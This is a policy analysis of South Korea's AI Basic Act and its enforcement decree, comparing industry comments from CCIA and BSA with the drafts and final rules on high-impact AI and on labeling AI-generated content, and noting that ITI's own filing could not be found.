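# ITI's 2025 comments on the enforcement decree of South Korea's AI Basic Act

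## The law, the draft decree and ITI's filing

The AI Basic Act, South Korea's general law on artificial intelligence, passed the National Assembly in December 2024 and took effect on 22 January 2026. It provides state support for the Korean AI industry and imposes duties on companies that develop AI or sell products and services built on it. The Act leaves many of the figures and criteria for those duties to an enforcement decree, a regulation that the president issues under the authority of a statute. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) drafted the decree in 2025, while companies, civic groups and foreign trade associations sent comments.

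The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a US trade association of technology companies, was one of the commenters. A search found neither a copy of its filing nor a press account of it, and ITI's website, the most likely place to find it, did not open, so what ITI asked for is not known. Two other technology trade associations, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, or CCIA (2025), and the Business Software Alliance, or BSA, commented on the same drafts, and their filings are public. Those filings are evidence of what parts of the industry wanted from MSIT, but not of what ITI wanted.

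### What the Act regulates

The official English index of the Act (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026) lists 43 numbered articles and three later insertions. Most of them deal with national planning, research support, training data, start-ups, data centers and AI clusters rather than regulation. The main duties for companies are in Articles 31 to 36, and Articles 40 and 43 cover investigations and fines.

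In *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, Eichen sorts these duties into three tracks. Transparency duties apply to generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video, and to high-impact AI. The Act defines high-impact AI as AI that is used in listed areas, such as health care, energy and hiring, and may significantly affect life, safety or basic rights. Safety duties apply to the largest models, which the law identifies by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The broadest set of duties, including risk management and human oversight, applies only to high-impact AI. A product can fall under more than one track. For example, a chatbot that screens job applicants is generative and may also be high-impact.

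The law also covers AI activities abroad that affect the Korean market or Korean users (Future of Privacy Forum, *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*), so an American association had a stake in the drafting. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, calls the Act the world's first fully implemented "horizontal" AI regime, meaning one law for all sectors. The European Union's AI Act is older but takes effect in stages. Korea moved early toward the European model, while the United States kept to rules for particular sectors and contexts. Park attributes Korea's move partly to the institutional incentives of the leading regulatory agency.

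Nearly all the duties fall on the "AI business operator", which the Act defines as anyone doing business related to the AI industry. The two kinds are development operators, which develop AI and provide it to others, and utilization operators, which use AI provided by development operators to offer products or services. English-language filings usually call them "developers" and "deployers". Users, the people or organizations that receive the finished product or service, have none of the operator's duties.

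Suppose a laboratory trains a language model, a software firm builds a résumé-screening service on it, and a manufacturer subscribes to that service. The laboratory is the developer, the software firm the deployer and the manufacturer the user. The job applicants are none of these, although the screening affects them most. In the EU's law, "deployer" means an organization that uses an AI system in its own work, so the manufacturer would be the deployer in this example. The exact scope of the Korean terms is also unsettled. CCIA opened its comments by asking for more precise definitions, and Korean companies were still asking in October 2026 whether a firm that builds AI only for its own staff counts as an operator.

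### Decree, notices and guidelines

According to Eichen's article, which first appeared as IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the statute gives little detail on the scope of the duties or on which company in the supply chain bears each one. The way the Assembly made the law may partly explain this. Members introduced separate AI bills after the new term began in June 2024, and a subcommittee consolidated them into one text that November, a month before the final vote. Leaving details to a decree is also practical because the government can amend it without a vote in the Assembly, which suits a figure that may quickly become outdated, such as a compute threshold.

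In a press release of 12 November 2025, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) said it aimed to reduce business risk by making abstract provisions concrete, with only the minimum necessary regulation. According to the release, the draft decree would also let the ministry add exceptions to the transparency duty later by notice, as technology changes.

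Notices and guidelines rank below the decree. Notices are binding rules, issued by MSIT itself, that prescribe how a company must carry out a duty. Guidelines explain how MSIT interprets the law, with examples, and are not binding. For example, Article 32 of the Act creates the safety duty, the decree sets the amount of compute at which it begins, a notice prescribes how to comply, and a guideline illustrates it. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* adds that the draft decree gave legal force to the rule on conduct outside Korea. BSA's filing lists the September 2025 package as one decree, two notices and five guidelines. They correspond to the Act as follows, with the decree's article numbers taken from the November draft.

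| Subject | Act | Draft decree | Notices and guidelines in the package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency and labeling | Article 31 | Article 22 | Guideline |
| Safety of large models | Article 32 | Article 23 | Notice and guideline |
| Confirming that AI is high-impact | Article 33 | Articles 24–25 | Guideline |
| Duties for high-impact AI | Article 34 | Article 26 | Notice and guideline |
| Impact assessment | Article 35 | Article 27 | Guideline |
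| Domestic representative | Article 36 | Article 28 | None |

A company can rely more on a concession in the decree than on one in a guideline, because the decree is law until the government amends it. A guideline states how MSIT intends to act, and MSIT can revise it at any time.

### From the first draft to entry into force

The Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024 by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions, and the government promulgated it on 21 January 2025. The government then had a year to write all the rules the Act had delegated. The first draft of the decree came late in that year, and the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* judges the year's preparations insufficient.

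On 8 September 2025 MSIT reported the draft to the National AI Strategy Committee, the presidential body that oversees AI policy. The plan at the time was to complete the decree within the year and hold back fines at first, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. On 17 September the ministry released the draft notices and guidelines and opened an informal consultation on the whole package.

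Early readers of the draft disagreed about whether it was too weak or too strong. Min considered the Act weak in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, written for an international audience that had expected something close to the EU's law. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank separate from ITI, took the opposite view. Its *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) praised the Act's industrial policy but objected to definitions broad enough to catch ordinary tools, and to labeling and compute rules that it considered blunt. The two judgments are compatible because a law with broad scope can still have light penalties.

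MSIT revised the draft and published it for formal comment on 12 November. The notice period ran for 40 days, to 22 December, according to Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*. Until 21 January 2026, the day before the Act took effect, people could also comment on the decree, notices and guidelines through the website of the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a public body that works for the ministry.

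On 24 December, two days after the formal comment period closed, MSIT disclosed five issues in the decree that had drawn heavy public comment, according to MLex's *South Korea says AI Act enforcement decree to be finalized soon*. MLex's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* reported that the government would finalize the decree largely as drafted. If so, outside comments had their best chance of changing the text between September and November, before the formal period began.

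The Act and the decree came into force on 22 January 2026. NIA published guidance documents explaining companies' duties the same day, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. MSIT put the notice on high-impact AI out for comment in March 2026 and the notice on safety in July, but had enacted neither by the end of October, according to *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (박, 2026) in the Busan Ilbo.

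### The grace period and the fines

The ministry set a grace period of at least one year. According to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, MSIT generally defers fact-finding investigations and administrative fines during that time, except in cases of serious social harm, such as loss of life or human-rights violations. The law's duties still apply, so a company that ignores them is in breach from the day the law takes effect. The grace period may end as early as January 2027.

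Even without the grace period, the fines are small. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) gives the maximum as 30 million won, about US$21,000, for failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI, failing to appoint a domestic representative, violating a corrective order or refusing an inspection. A foreign company can be required to appoint a representative once its yearly revenue reaches 1 trillion won, and the maximum fine is 0.003% of that sum. A fine this small can hardly worry a large American firm. MSIT's power to order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety is a much greater risk, and the cost of building Korean notices, labels and records into a product sold worldwide probably is too.

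### Amendment work in 2026

The Assembly passed the first amendments to the Act on 30 December 2025, before the law was in force. According to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a law firm's note on the matching changes to the decree, they mainly concern promotion, such as public procurement of AI products and a wider definition of groups with poor access to AI. MSIT scheduled that part for 21 July 2026. On 13 October, 이 (2026) reported in *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화* that another amendment requires publicly funded training data to go into a shared national hub. Neither round of amendments changes the duties that foreign companies had been arguing about.

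A study group of about 50 people, which MSIT set up at the end of March 2026, is working on those duties. It has divisions for legal scholarship, industry and civil society. A smaller working group began turning its discussions into draft articles in September, according to the ZDNet Korea report *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다* (이, 2026). NIA, which runs the working group, was considering alternative versions of an article where opinion is sharply split. The study group is also looking at AI agents and at AI in robots and other machines, and MSIT planned to push the reform forward in the fourth quarter of the year.

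Assembly members introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). Some would relax the labeling duty or divide it between developers and deployers. Others would add controls on high-risk models and on agents, or bring workplace management systems under the high-impact rules.

Business groups disagree on timing. In August, BSA (2026) asked MSIT to defer the safety notice until the review of the Act is over, because companies might otherwise prepare for obligations that soon change. In October, the Federation of Korean Industries, which represents the country's large companies, asked the ministry to settle both notices quickly because its members could not tell what to prepare. The federation's 19 requests also included exempting ordinary in-house AI, narrowing the definition of generative AI, and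 dividing duties between developers and deployers according to their roles.

On 6 November the AI strategy committee set a general policy that ministries should amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before proposing new ones, with national defense and security as the main exception. Rules for companies are to clarify existing standards rather than add duties. 김 (2026) reports in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* that members of the current Assembly had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, against 170 in the whole previous four-year term. The committee did allow for new restrictions, promising quick legislation where misuse of AI endangers life or basic rights and existing law cannot deal with it. The decree of January 2026 is the final text of the process that ITI commented on, but it may soon change.

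### ITI and its interest in Korean rules

ITI was founded in 1916, and its chief executive is Jason Oxman. Technology Magazine's *Top 10 Technology Associations* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Amazon and Intel among ITI's members. Mike Flynn, an ITI senior vice president, told a US Senate committee in June 2026 that it represents 80 companies, including chipmakers, leading AI laboratories, cloud providers and application developers.

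The Korean law affects ITI's members in different ways. The compute threshold concerns the few companies that train the largest models, while labeling concerns any company whose product generates images or text for Korean users. The International Trade Administration says American AI, platform, cloud and enterprise software companies that serve Korea from abroad are the most likely to need a domestic representative, and it advises them to deal with the Act before they enter the market. Members' interests may also differ. For example, a rule that moves responsibility from deployers to developers helps a company that builds on other firms' models but burdens the company that supplies them.

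Flynn (2026) set out ITI's general outlook in *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*. He urged the US government to reduce foreign tariff and non-tariff barriers and to oppose duplicate certification requirements abroad. He argued that a rule aimed at one layer of the industry, such as models, also affects cloud services and chips, and he urged governments to consult industry before settling their rules. The testimony does not mention Korea, and its positions are broad enough to fit almost any request to MSIT, so they do not show what the filing argued in general or what it praised.

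In August 2025, several American associations wrote to the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, asking for a Korean commitment to delay the Act or its enforcement. ITI is not among the signatories listed in CCIA's *Korea Digital Trade Multi-association Letter to Sec. Lutnick* (2025), though this does not mean that it opposed a delay.

The filing's signatory and exact date are unknown. Without the date, it is unclear which draft of the decree ITI was answering, since both drafts date from 2025. CCIA and BSA both filed in October 2025, in response to the September draft. A filing from late November or December would have responded to the revised draft, in which MSIT had already taken account of the first comments.

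### How to compare requests with the final decree

The natural way to measure what a commenter achieved is to follow each rule through three texts: the September draft, the November draft and the decree in force since January 2026. A request counts as adopted if the decree changed as the commenter asked. It counts as partly adopted if the decree made only part of the requested change, or if MSIT left the decree alone but granted the point in a guideline, which does not bind the ministry. It counts as rejected if the rule stayed as it was. If the draft under comment already contained what the commenter wanted, the request counts as already met, and the commenter deserves no credit.

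A comment filed in December cannot have caused a change that first appeared in the November draft. Even when a request came before a matching change, the match does not prove influence, because MSIT was also hearing from Korean companies, civic groups and other ministries, and several of them may have asked for the same thing. CCIA's and BSA's requests can be compared with the three Korean texts wherever those requests are in writing, but the same comparison for ITI requires its filing.

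## High-impact AI: which systems count and who is responsible

The high-impact rules are in Articles 33 to 35 of the AI Basic Act and Articles 24 to 27 of the draft decree. ITI's requests about these rules are unknown. CCIA proposed new wording for draft Articles 24, 26 and 27, and BSA commented on both the September and November drafts.

### The test for high-impact AI

The definition requires both a listed area of use and a significant effect on life, safety or basic rights. Besides energy and health care, the areas include digital medical devices, biometric analysis for criminal investigations, and the operation of vehicles and transport systems, according to Chambers, a publisher of legal guides. The Future of Privacy Forum also lists public decision-making and education. The item covering judgments or evaluations that significantly affect a person's rights or obligations, such as recruitment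 or loan screening, is much more open-ended than the others.

The last clause in the list lets the government add areas by decree. MSIT added none in its first draft, as Min pointed out, and concentrated on how to judge a system's effect. Under draft Article 24, the ministry would weigh the severity and frequency of risks to safety and basic rights, and the particular features of the area of use. It would also consider the company's own prior review and the advice of an expert committee, if one was consulted.

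These factors have no weights and no cutoff, so two careful companies could classify similar products differently. Software that rejects job applicants by score is easy to classify, but software that only sorts applications for a recruiter who reads them all is harder, because the order may influence the recruiter's decision without determining it.

CCIA wanted the test to cover only systems intended for use in high-risk contexts. It worried about general-purpose AI, which can write marketing copy for one customer and assess patients for another. If classification depended only on use, a customer's decision could turn the developer into a supplier of high-impact AI. The weakness of an intent test is that a developer could disclaim hiring or medical uses in its terms of service and still sell to companies it knows work in those fields.

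Six months after the law took effect, industry was still worried about the criteria for high-impact AI, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026). The Electronic Times' *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (2026) reported continuing confusion about the criteria in September, although companies had detailed guidelines by then.

### Asking the ministry to confirm a system's status

A company first judges for itself whether its system is high-impact, and can then ask MSIT for a decision. *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026), a note the law firm Shin & Kim wrote after the Act took effect, describes both steps. According to Chambers, a foreign company that must have a domestic representative makes the request through that representative.

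Under the September draft, the ministry would have 30 days to reply to a request and could take up to 30 more for a complex or important product. A company that disagreed would have ten days to ask the ministry to reconsider. The ministry would then have to consult the expert committee and answer within another 30 days. CCIA put the longest wait at 90 days, but a contested case could take 100 days from the first request to the last reply if the company's ten days are included.

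This matters most to a company that has not launched yet. If it follows the International Trade Administration's advice to deal with the Act before entering the market, it may have to delay its release by three months to get certainty. CCIA suggested a faster track for systems that are clearly unlikely to qualify as high-impact, with a reply in perhaps 15 days. It also suggested a safe harbor, so that a company that went ahead on a reasonable judgment while waiting would not be liable if MSIT later found its system to be high-impact. CCIA presents these as alternatives in its argument but includes both in its proposed wording.

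The fast track would require little from the ministry beyond staff time. The safe harbor is more debatable, since a company could file a request mainly to gain protection while it sells a risky product. CCIA's condition that the judgment be reasonable would limit this, but someone would have to decide afterward whether it was. The grace period gives companies some of the same protection for now.

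### The duties that follow

A company responsible for high-impact AI has five main duties under Article 34. It must plan for and manage risks, have standards for explaining how the AI reaches its results, protect users, have a human supervise the AI, and document what it has done. Draft Article 26 would require the company to post on its website the main points of its risk management policy and organization, its standards for explanation, its measures to protect users, and the name and contact details of the person who supervises the system. The company could leave out trade secrets, and it would have to keep written evidence of its measures for five years.

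CCIA asked MSIT to remove the website requirement or narrow it substantially. It argued that the Act does not require companies to publish internal risk policies, so the decree went beyond it. It also considered the trade-secret exception too narrow, because the documents may contain personal data, security details or sensitive operational information that is not a trade secret. It suggested that the ministry could inspect such documents in confidence instead. The security concern is fair, but MSIT could have met it with a longer list of exceptions. Confidential inspection would leave the public unable to see whether a company had a policy.

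The draft also offered two ways to comply without repeating work. If a developer had already carried out the measures, a deployer that did not significantly change the system's functions would count as compliant. A company that had taken the matching steps under one of the sector laws in the decree's annex would not have to take them again. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2025) presented the sector-law rule in its November press release, where it also responded generally to the first round of comments, saying it had reviewed them and reflected them in the revised draft.

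In December, BSA (2025) urged the ministry to suspend the obligations on businesses and withdraw some of the amendments. The Korean version of the filing, BSA's *「인공지능 발전과 신뢰 기반 조성 등에 관한 기본법」 시행령(안)* (2025), refers to obligations that MSIT had added, so at least one industry group thought the revision had made the decree stricter in places.

Article 35 on impact assessment is weaker than Article 34 because it only requires companies to try to carry one out, as Chambers explains. Under draft Article 27, an assessment would identify the people or groups whose basic rights the system may affect, which rights those are, and the likely social and economic consequences. It would also describe how people use the system, the indicators behind the assessment and how the company calculated them, and the plans for preventing harm and remedying any losses. If the assessment showed that improvements were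 needed, the company would add a plan for making them. CCIA wanted deployers to have the main responsibility for these assessments, and it asked MSIT to accept equivalent ones made under international frameworks such as those of the OECD or ISO.

According to Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026), a company that breaks the high-impact rules risks a fine only if it ignores a corrective order from MSIT. A company that waits for an order before complying therefore loses little money, although it may have to rework a product already on the market.

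ITIF objected to the whole approach and proposed replacing Articles 33 to 35 with performance-based rules. Under such rules, a regulator sets the result a system must achieve, such as a maximum error rate, and companies choose how to achieve it. This would suit systems whose errors are easy to count, but it is harder to apply to hiring, where no one observes how rejected applicants would have done in the job.

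### Developers, deployers and general-purpose models

Most of CCIA's requests rest on the argument that whoever controls the final use of a system is best placed to manage its risks. Deployers choose the purpose and the setting, and they often alter the model or design the interface where people see its output. A developer abroad may not know about any of this. CCIA therefore asked MSIT to place the main duties on deployers and give developers a supporting role.

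It also proposed that if a deployer substantially modifies a general-purpose AI system for a high-impact use the developer did not intend, the deployer should take over the obligations of the high-impact AI developer. CCIA argued that developers would otherwise face unpredictable liability and might stop offering general-purpose systems. It wanted a clearer definition of "user", limited to the end user who receives the finished product. Otherwise, a company that builds another firm's model into its own service could appear to be both a user and an operator, because it receives AI from one firm and supplies it to others.

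BSA took a different approach, asking that the high-impact duties apply to AI systems and not to models. A model is the trained component, while a system is the product built around it. The distinction matters commercially to BSA's members, which sell both finished AI products and tools that other companies use to build their own. For a laboratory that supplies only a model, the two proposals would have much the same effect, since most of the work would pass to its customers.

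The case for making deployers responsible is strongest on context, because a model developer cannot know which questions a bank will ask about a borrower or what it will do with the answers. The case is weaker on technical matters, such as what data went into the model or how the developer tested it for bias. CCIA conceded that deployers often need details only developers can provide, and proposed requiring developers to make reasonable efforts to supply them. The September draft already had a similar provision for the Article 34 duties, under which developers "shall endeavor to cooperate" with a deployer's request. Under either provision, a small Korean firm would be relying on the goodwill of a much larger supplier.

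The final text is Presidential Decree No. 36053 of 21 January 2026, according to DLA Piper. The classes below rest on indirect evidence from the November draft, the press report that MSIT was finalizing the decree largely as drafted, and the requests companies were still making in 2026. A line-by-line reading of the decree could change them. "Not established" marks the points this evidence does not settle.

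| CCIA's request | September draft | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Count only systems intended for high-risk uses | Area of use, plus seriousness and frequency of risk | Not established |
| Answer clear cases in less than 30 days | 30 days, with up to 30 more | Probably rejected |
| No liability while a request is pending | No such protection | Not established |
| Put the main duties on deployers | Duties on operators generally | Probably rejected |
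| Remove or narrow the website posting | Posting, except for trade secrets | Not established |
| Have developers give deployers information | Developers must endeavor to cooperate | Already met for Article 34, not established for impact assessments |
| Accept equivalent foreign impact assessments | No such rule | Not established |

On timing, Asia Business Daily's *Generative and High-Impact AI Must Be Clearly Labeled as 'AI'* reported that MSIT still had a 30-day procedure in November. According to 박, the Federation of Korean Industries was still asking for a division of duties in October 2026. The outcome of BSA's request about models is not established.

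### The case that the category is too narrow

Korean civic groups, by contrast, criticized the same draft as too weak. Lee (2025), in *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope*, reported that they called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry warned that it would damage Korea's competitiveness in AI. The civic groups considered the high-impact category too narrow. They also objected that hospitals, employers and banks count only as users when they apply a system they bought to patients, job applicants or borrowers, and so have no duty to explain the results.

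The second objection is more serious because adding areas to the list would not resolve it. Hiring is already on the list, and the employer still has no operator's duties. MSIT said generally that it had put promotion ahead of regulation because of international trends and the growth of the domestic industry. That is a reason for light duties, but it does not explain why the organization that makes the decision should have none, when the EU's law treats the same organization as a deployer.

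Data protection law fills part of the gap by giving people rights over automated decisions, as Chambers notes. How much it helps depends on what counts as automated, because an employer whose staff glance at a score before confirming it could argue that a person made the decision.

Two 2026 bills respond to parts of the criticism. One, from Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party and ten other members, would expand the high-impact category to include AI that significantly affects job placement, task allocation or personnel management. According to 안, its sponsors argue that employers now use AI well beyond recruitment and may use it to control workers excessively. As reported, the bill would not make employers operators.

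The other bill, from Cha Ji-ho of the Democratic Party and 11 colleagues, would let people demand an explanation or a review of AI decisions in public services, as ZDNet Korea's *국회, 'AI기본사회법' 발의* (2026) reported. This is close to what the civic groups wanted, but it would not help someone turned down by a private company.

ZDNet Korea's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (2026), which cites Kang Ji-won of the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee, reported lawyers' criticism in November that it remains unclear who owes which duties. The lawyers also said Korea lacks adequate procedures for assigning responsibility and compensating victims when an AI system acts on its own and causes an accident.

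### An example: screening job applicants

Suppose an American developer licenses a general-purpose language model to a Korean software firm. The firm builds a tool that scores job applications, and an employer uses the scores to reject most of them unread. The Act names recruitment as an example of a listed area, and a rejection affects the applicant, so the tool is very probably high-impact. MSIT's draft guideline also covered recruitment, according to Baker Botts.

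The Korean firm has the clearest duties. It must assess whether the tool is high-impact, and it can ask MSIT to confirm the result. It must meet all five duties under Article 34 and should try to carry out an impact assessment. It can hardly rely on the American developer's work, because turning a general model into a scoring tool looks like a significant change of function, and a developer that did not have hiring in mind is unlikely to have prepared explanations for rejected applicants.

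The American developer is an operator, and under the draft it should at least try to answer the Korean firm's requests for information. It is unclear whether the developer also owes the full set of duties. That depends on whether a customer's use of a general-purpose model makes it high-impact AI, a question CCIA wanted settled. The developer would have a weaker case against owing those duties if it had advertised the model for recruitment or helped to adapt it.

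The employer is a user and has no obligations under these articles, although it chose the tool and set the score below which it rejects people. The September draft would have required the software firm to post its standards for explanation and a contact on its website, where an applicant who wants to know what happened could find them. CCIA asked MSIT to remove or narrow this requirement. Even with it, the applicant would have to know which firm's tool the employer used.

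The answer may change if the employer builds the tool itself. Korean companies complain that in-house AI faces the same rules as services for outside customers. If they are right, an employer that develops its own screening tool takes on all the duties it would avoid by buying one, even though the applicants would be in the same position either way.

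## Labeling AI-generated content

Article 31 of the Act sets three transparency duties, which apply at different times and take different forms. The decree gives the details, in Article 22 of the draft and Article 23 of the final version. ITI's requests on labeling are unknown, so this section discusses industry requests from CCIA and BSA.

### The three duties

Under Article 31(1), an operator that offers a product or service using high-impact or generative AI must tell users so in advance. Shin & Kim's *The AI Basic Act and the Content Industry* (2026) lists the accepted ways to do this: the operator can state it in the contract or terms of use, show it on the screen, or, if the service is offline, post a sign where customers will see it before they start. This notice covers the service as a whole, not any particular output.

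Article 31(2) requires operators to mark the output of generative AI, including text, as AI-generated. The mark can be readable by either people or machines. An operator that chooses a machine-readable mark must also tell the user at least once, in writing or speech, that AI generated the output.

Article 31(3) covers sound, images and video that are hard to distinguish from reality, which Shin & Kim calls deepfake output. It does not require a real person to appear, so a photorealistic picture of an invented person can qualify. The operator must disclose the use of AI in a way that users clearly recognize, taking into account the main users' age, physical abilities and social circumstances. For artistic or creative works, the operator may make the disclosure in a way that does not spoil the audience's enjoyment, for example before or after the main content.

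Someone who only uses AI output in their own content counts as a user, not an operator, so none of the three duties apply to them. Shin & Kim gives the example of a YouTuber who makes videos with Sora, OpenAI's video generator.

The September draft lifted the duties where the use of AI was already obvious, where an operator used the system only for its own internal business, and in other cases the minister might define. These exemptions probably survived, since the government finalized the decree largely as drafted. The internal exemption would cover a bank whose staff draft memos with the bank's own chatbot. It would not clearly cover a software firm that sells the bank a chatbot, because the firm is supplying a customer. CCIA's summary of the draft mentions no separate exemption for sales between businesses.

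A company can be fined directly for failing to give the advance notice, but it can be fined for a missing label only if it ignores an order to correct it.

### Labels inside a service and on exported files

Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled?* reported that MSIT's transparency guideline is more lenient about output that stays inside a service than about output that leaves it. The ministry released a revised version of the guideline on 27 January 2026, five days after the law took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guideline on Artificial Intelligence Transparency Obligations*.

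Inside a service, the operator can usually give notice through the interface. A chatbot can show a notice at the start of the conversation or a permanent logo. A game can identify an AI character by its name or in its first lines of dialogue. A voice assistant that the user activates does not have to repeat the notice with every answer, and a document-drafting tool does not have to label each draft if it displays a logo and informs users beforehand.

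If users can download or share the output, the label has to be on the output itself. An image can carry a visible logo or an invisible mark, and a text file can carry a line in its header or metadata. A code generator can put the label in a comment. For audio, a short spoken statement at the beginning is enough. This addresses CCIA's complaint that the draft guideline was unclear about the form of audio disclosure.

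The guideline is strictest on deepfakes, for which it does not accept machine-readable marks. A realistic video normally needs a logo or similar sign throughout the AI-generated part. The decree is looser, because it allows disclosure that users can easily check by sight, by hearing or with software. A company that relied on software alone would therefore have some support in the decree, but would go against MSIT's published interpretation.

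### How machine-readable marks work

The two main kinds of machine-readable mark are signed metadata, which is stored alongside the content in a file, and watermarks, which are part of the content.

The best-known standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The generating software writes a record, called a manifest, of which tool made the file and what edits followed. It also adds a hash, a short string computed from the content that changes if anyone alters the content. The company behind the software then signs the manifest with a secret key. Anyone with suitable software can check the signature against the company's public certificate and recompute the hash to see whether it matches the one in the manifest.

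A signed manifest is hard to forge, but it can easily be removed from a file. Many websites and programs drop metadata when they compress or convert a file, and a screenshot creates a new file without any. Someone who wants to hide an image's origin can also delete the manifest. The file then looks like any other unsigned image, so a missing manifest does not prove anything about the image's origin.

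A watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels or sound. In a simple version, the generator raises or lowers the brightness of each pixel by one level out of 256, which no viewer would notice, following a secret pattern of pluses and minuses. To find the mark, a detector takes each pixel's difference from the average brightness, flips the sign wherever the pattern has a minus, and adds up the results. Suppose the image has a million pixels whose brightness typically differs from the average by 20 levels. Without a watermark, the positive and negative values mostly cancel, and the total is typically within about 20,000 of zero (20 times the square root of a million). The watermark adds a million to the total, 50 times as much. If someone crops the picture to a quarter of its size, the watermark still adds 25 times as much as the typical total without one, provided the detector can line up the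 pattern.

Watermarks can survive screenshots and moderate compression, which usually remove metadata. They fail when someone distorts the image heavily or has another AI model redraw it. Detecting a watermark also requires knowing its pattern, so a website would need a separate tool for each generator unless companies agreed on a common pattern. The C2PA standard allows a company to combine the two methods, so that software can use the watermark to find a stored copy of the metadata if the original is lost.

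### The dispute over form

The September draft let operators mark output in a form readable by people or machines. The November draft kept both options but required operators who used a machine-readable mark to also notify users at least once. In its filing of 22 December 2025, BSA asked MSIT to restore the September wording.

BSA argued that the added notice duplicated the mark and defeated the purpose of allowing machine-readable labels. It also thought the notice conflicted with the draft guideline, which accepted invisible marks that software could verify and supported international standards such as C2PA. BSA found it unclear what "at least once" meant for services that generate content continuously or in conversation. It warned that users who see too many notices stop paying attention to them.

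MSIT did not restore the September text. In the Korean version of Shin & Kim's note, the final rule is worded nearly the same as the November draft. The guideline now applies the rule to exported files by requiring a notice at download. However, its rules for chatbots and voice assistants settle part of BSA's question about repetition.

BSA has a good point about downloads. The person who downloads an image from a generator already knows that AI made it. People who see it later may be deceived, but the one-time notice does not reach them. For ordinary images, the November change therefore adds a step for the company but does little to protect later viewers. The change is more useful when someone receives AI output without asking for it, such as a customer who is sent an automatically written report.

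The argument for visible labels is that people scrolling through videos on a phone will not check a file's metadata. Deepfakes are a pressing concern in Korea. Research by the identity protection company Security Hero found that 53% of the people shown in deepfake pornography are Korean, according to the International Bar Association's *South Korea hopes to become AI leader*. A visible label can keep viewers from mistaking a fake for a recording, but it does little for the victim of a sexual deepfake, who is harmed even if everyone knows the image is fake. People who make such images also will not keep the label on. Visible labels work best for content from ordinary services whose users aren't trying to deceive anyone.

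### Who should label, and what

CCIA wanted the transparency duties to apply only to deployers, for much the same reasons as with high-impact AI. BSA went further for realistic images, sound and video, asking MSIT to put the duty on whoever publishes or distributes the content, and only when it becomes public. It argued that publishers know the context and can judge whether an audience might mistake the content for real, while those who generate it would have to guess and would label too much.

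Both proposals have a practical weakness. A generator can mark every file automatically, and MSIT can supervise a limited number of generators far more easily than everyone who posts a picture. The generator can also judge to some extent how realistic its output is, even if it does not know where the image will appear. Requiring publishers to label content would be a useful addition, since it covers the moment when the public sees the content, but as a replacement it would depend on the honesty of the people most likely to mislead.

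MSIT kept the duty on operators. Shin & Kim reproduces an example from the guidelines about software that makes film actors look younger. The company that develops the software and the company that offers it as a service to filmmakers both have transparency duties. The film producer is a user and has no duties, and neither do the streaming platform and its subscribers.

BSA also asked for an exemption for minor edits that do not change the meaning of the content, such as adjusting brightness, resizing or removing background noise. Its examples were a photographer who uses AI to blur license plates and a journalist who uses it to subtitle a press conference. The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for standard editing. Such exemptions can be hard to apply in borderline cases. For example, BSA's list includes filters, but a filter that smooths skin in a cosmetics advertisement changes the information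 the customer is looking for.

The table classifies the requests by the same method used for high-impact AI. Classifications marked "probably" are based on Shin & Kim's account of the final rules, later complaints, or the report that MSIT kept most of the draft.

| Request | Made by | What happened | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the duties on deployers only | CCIA | Developers still have duties in MSIT's film example | Probably rejected |
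| Let one label satisfy both Article 31(2) and 31(3) | CCIA | The November draft waived the ordinary mark where the operator clearly discloses a deepfake | Probably adopted |
| Accept compliance with equivalent foreign rules | CCIA | Not among the forms of notice Shin & Kim lists | Probably rejected |
| Clarify disclosure for audio | CCIA | The guideline accepts a statement at the start | Partly adopted |
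| Restore the September rule on machine-readable marks | BSA | The final decree kept the extra notice | Rejected |
| Require labels only as far as technically feasible | BSA | No evidence either way | Not established |
| Make publishers responsible, for public content only | BSA | Operators remain responsible | Rejected |
| Exempt minor edits | BSA | Industry still raised the problem in 2026 | Probably rejected |

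CCIA filed its request for a single label in October, before the November draft appeared, so the timing at least allows for some influence.

### An example: an advertisement made with a foreign image generator

Suppose a studio in Seoul uses an American image generator to make a photorealistic picture of a woman drinking coffee. A coffee company then runs the picture as an advertisement on a Korean website.

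The American company is an operator, and the law applies to it because it serves a user in Korea. It must tell the studio in advance that the service uses generative AI, which it can do in its terms of use. It must also label the picture when the studio downloads it. Because the woman in the picture looks real, the guideline requires a visible label. For a cartoon, C2PA metadata and a short message at download would be enough. The company might argue that the advertisement is a creative work and deserves a less obtrusive label, but it is unclear whether MSIT would accept this for advertising. The company also may not know that the picture is for an advertisement.

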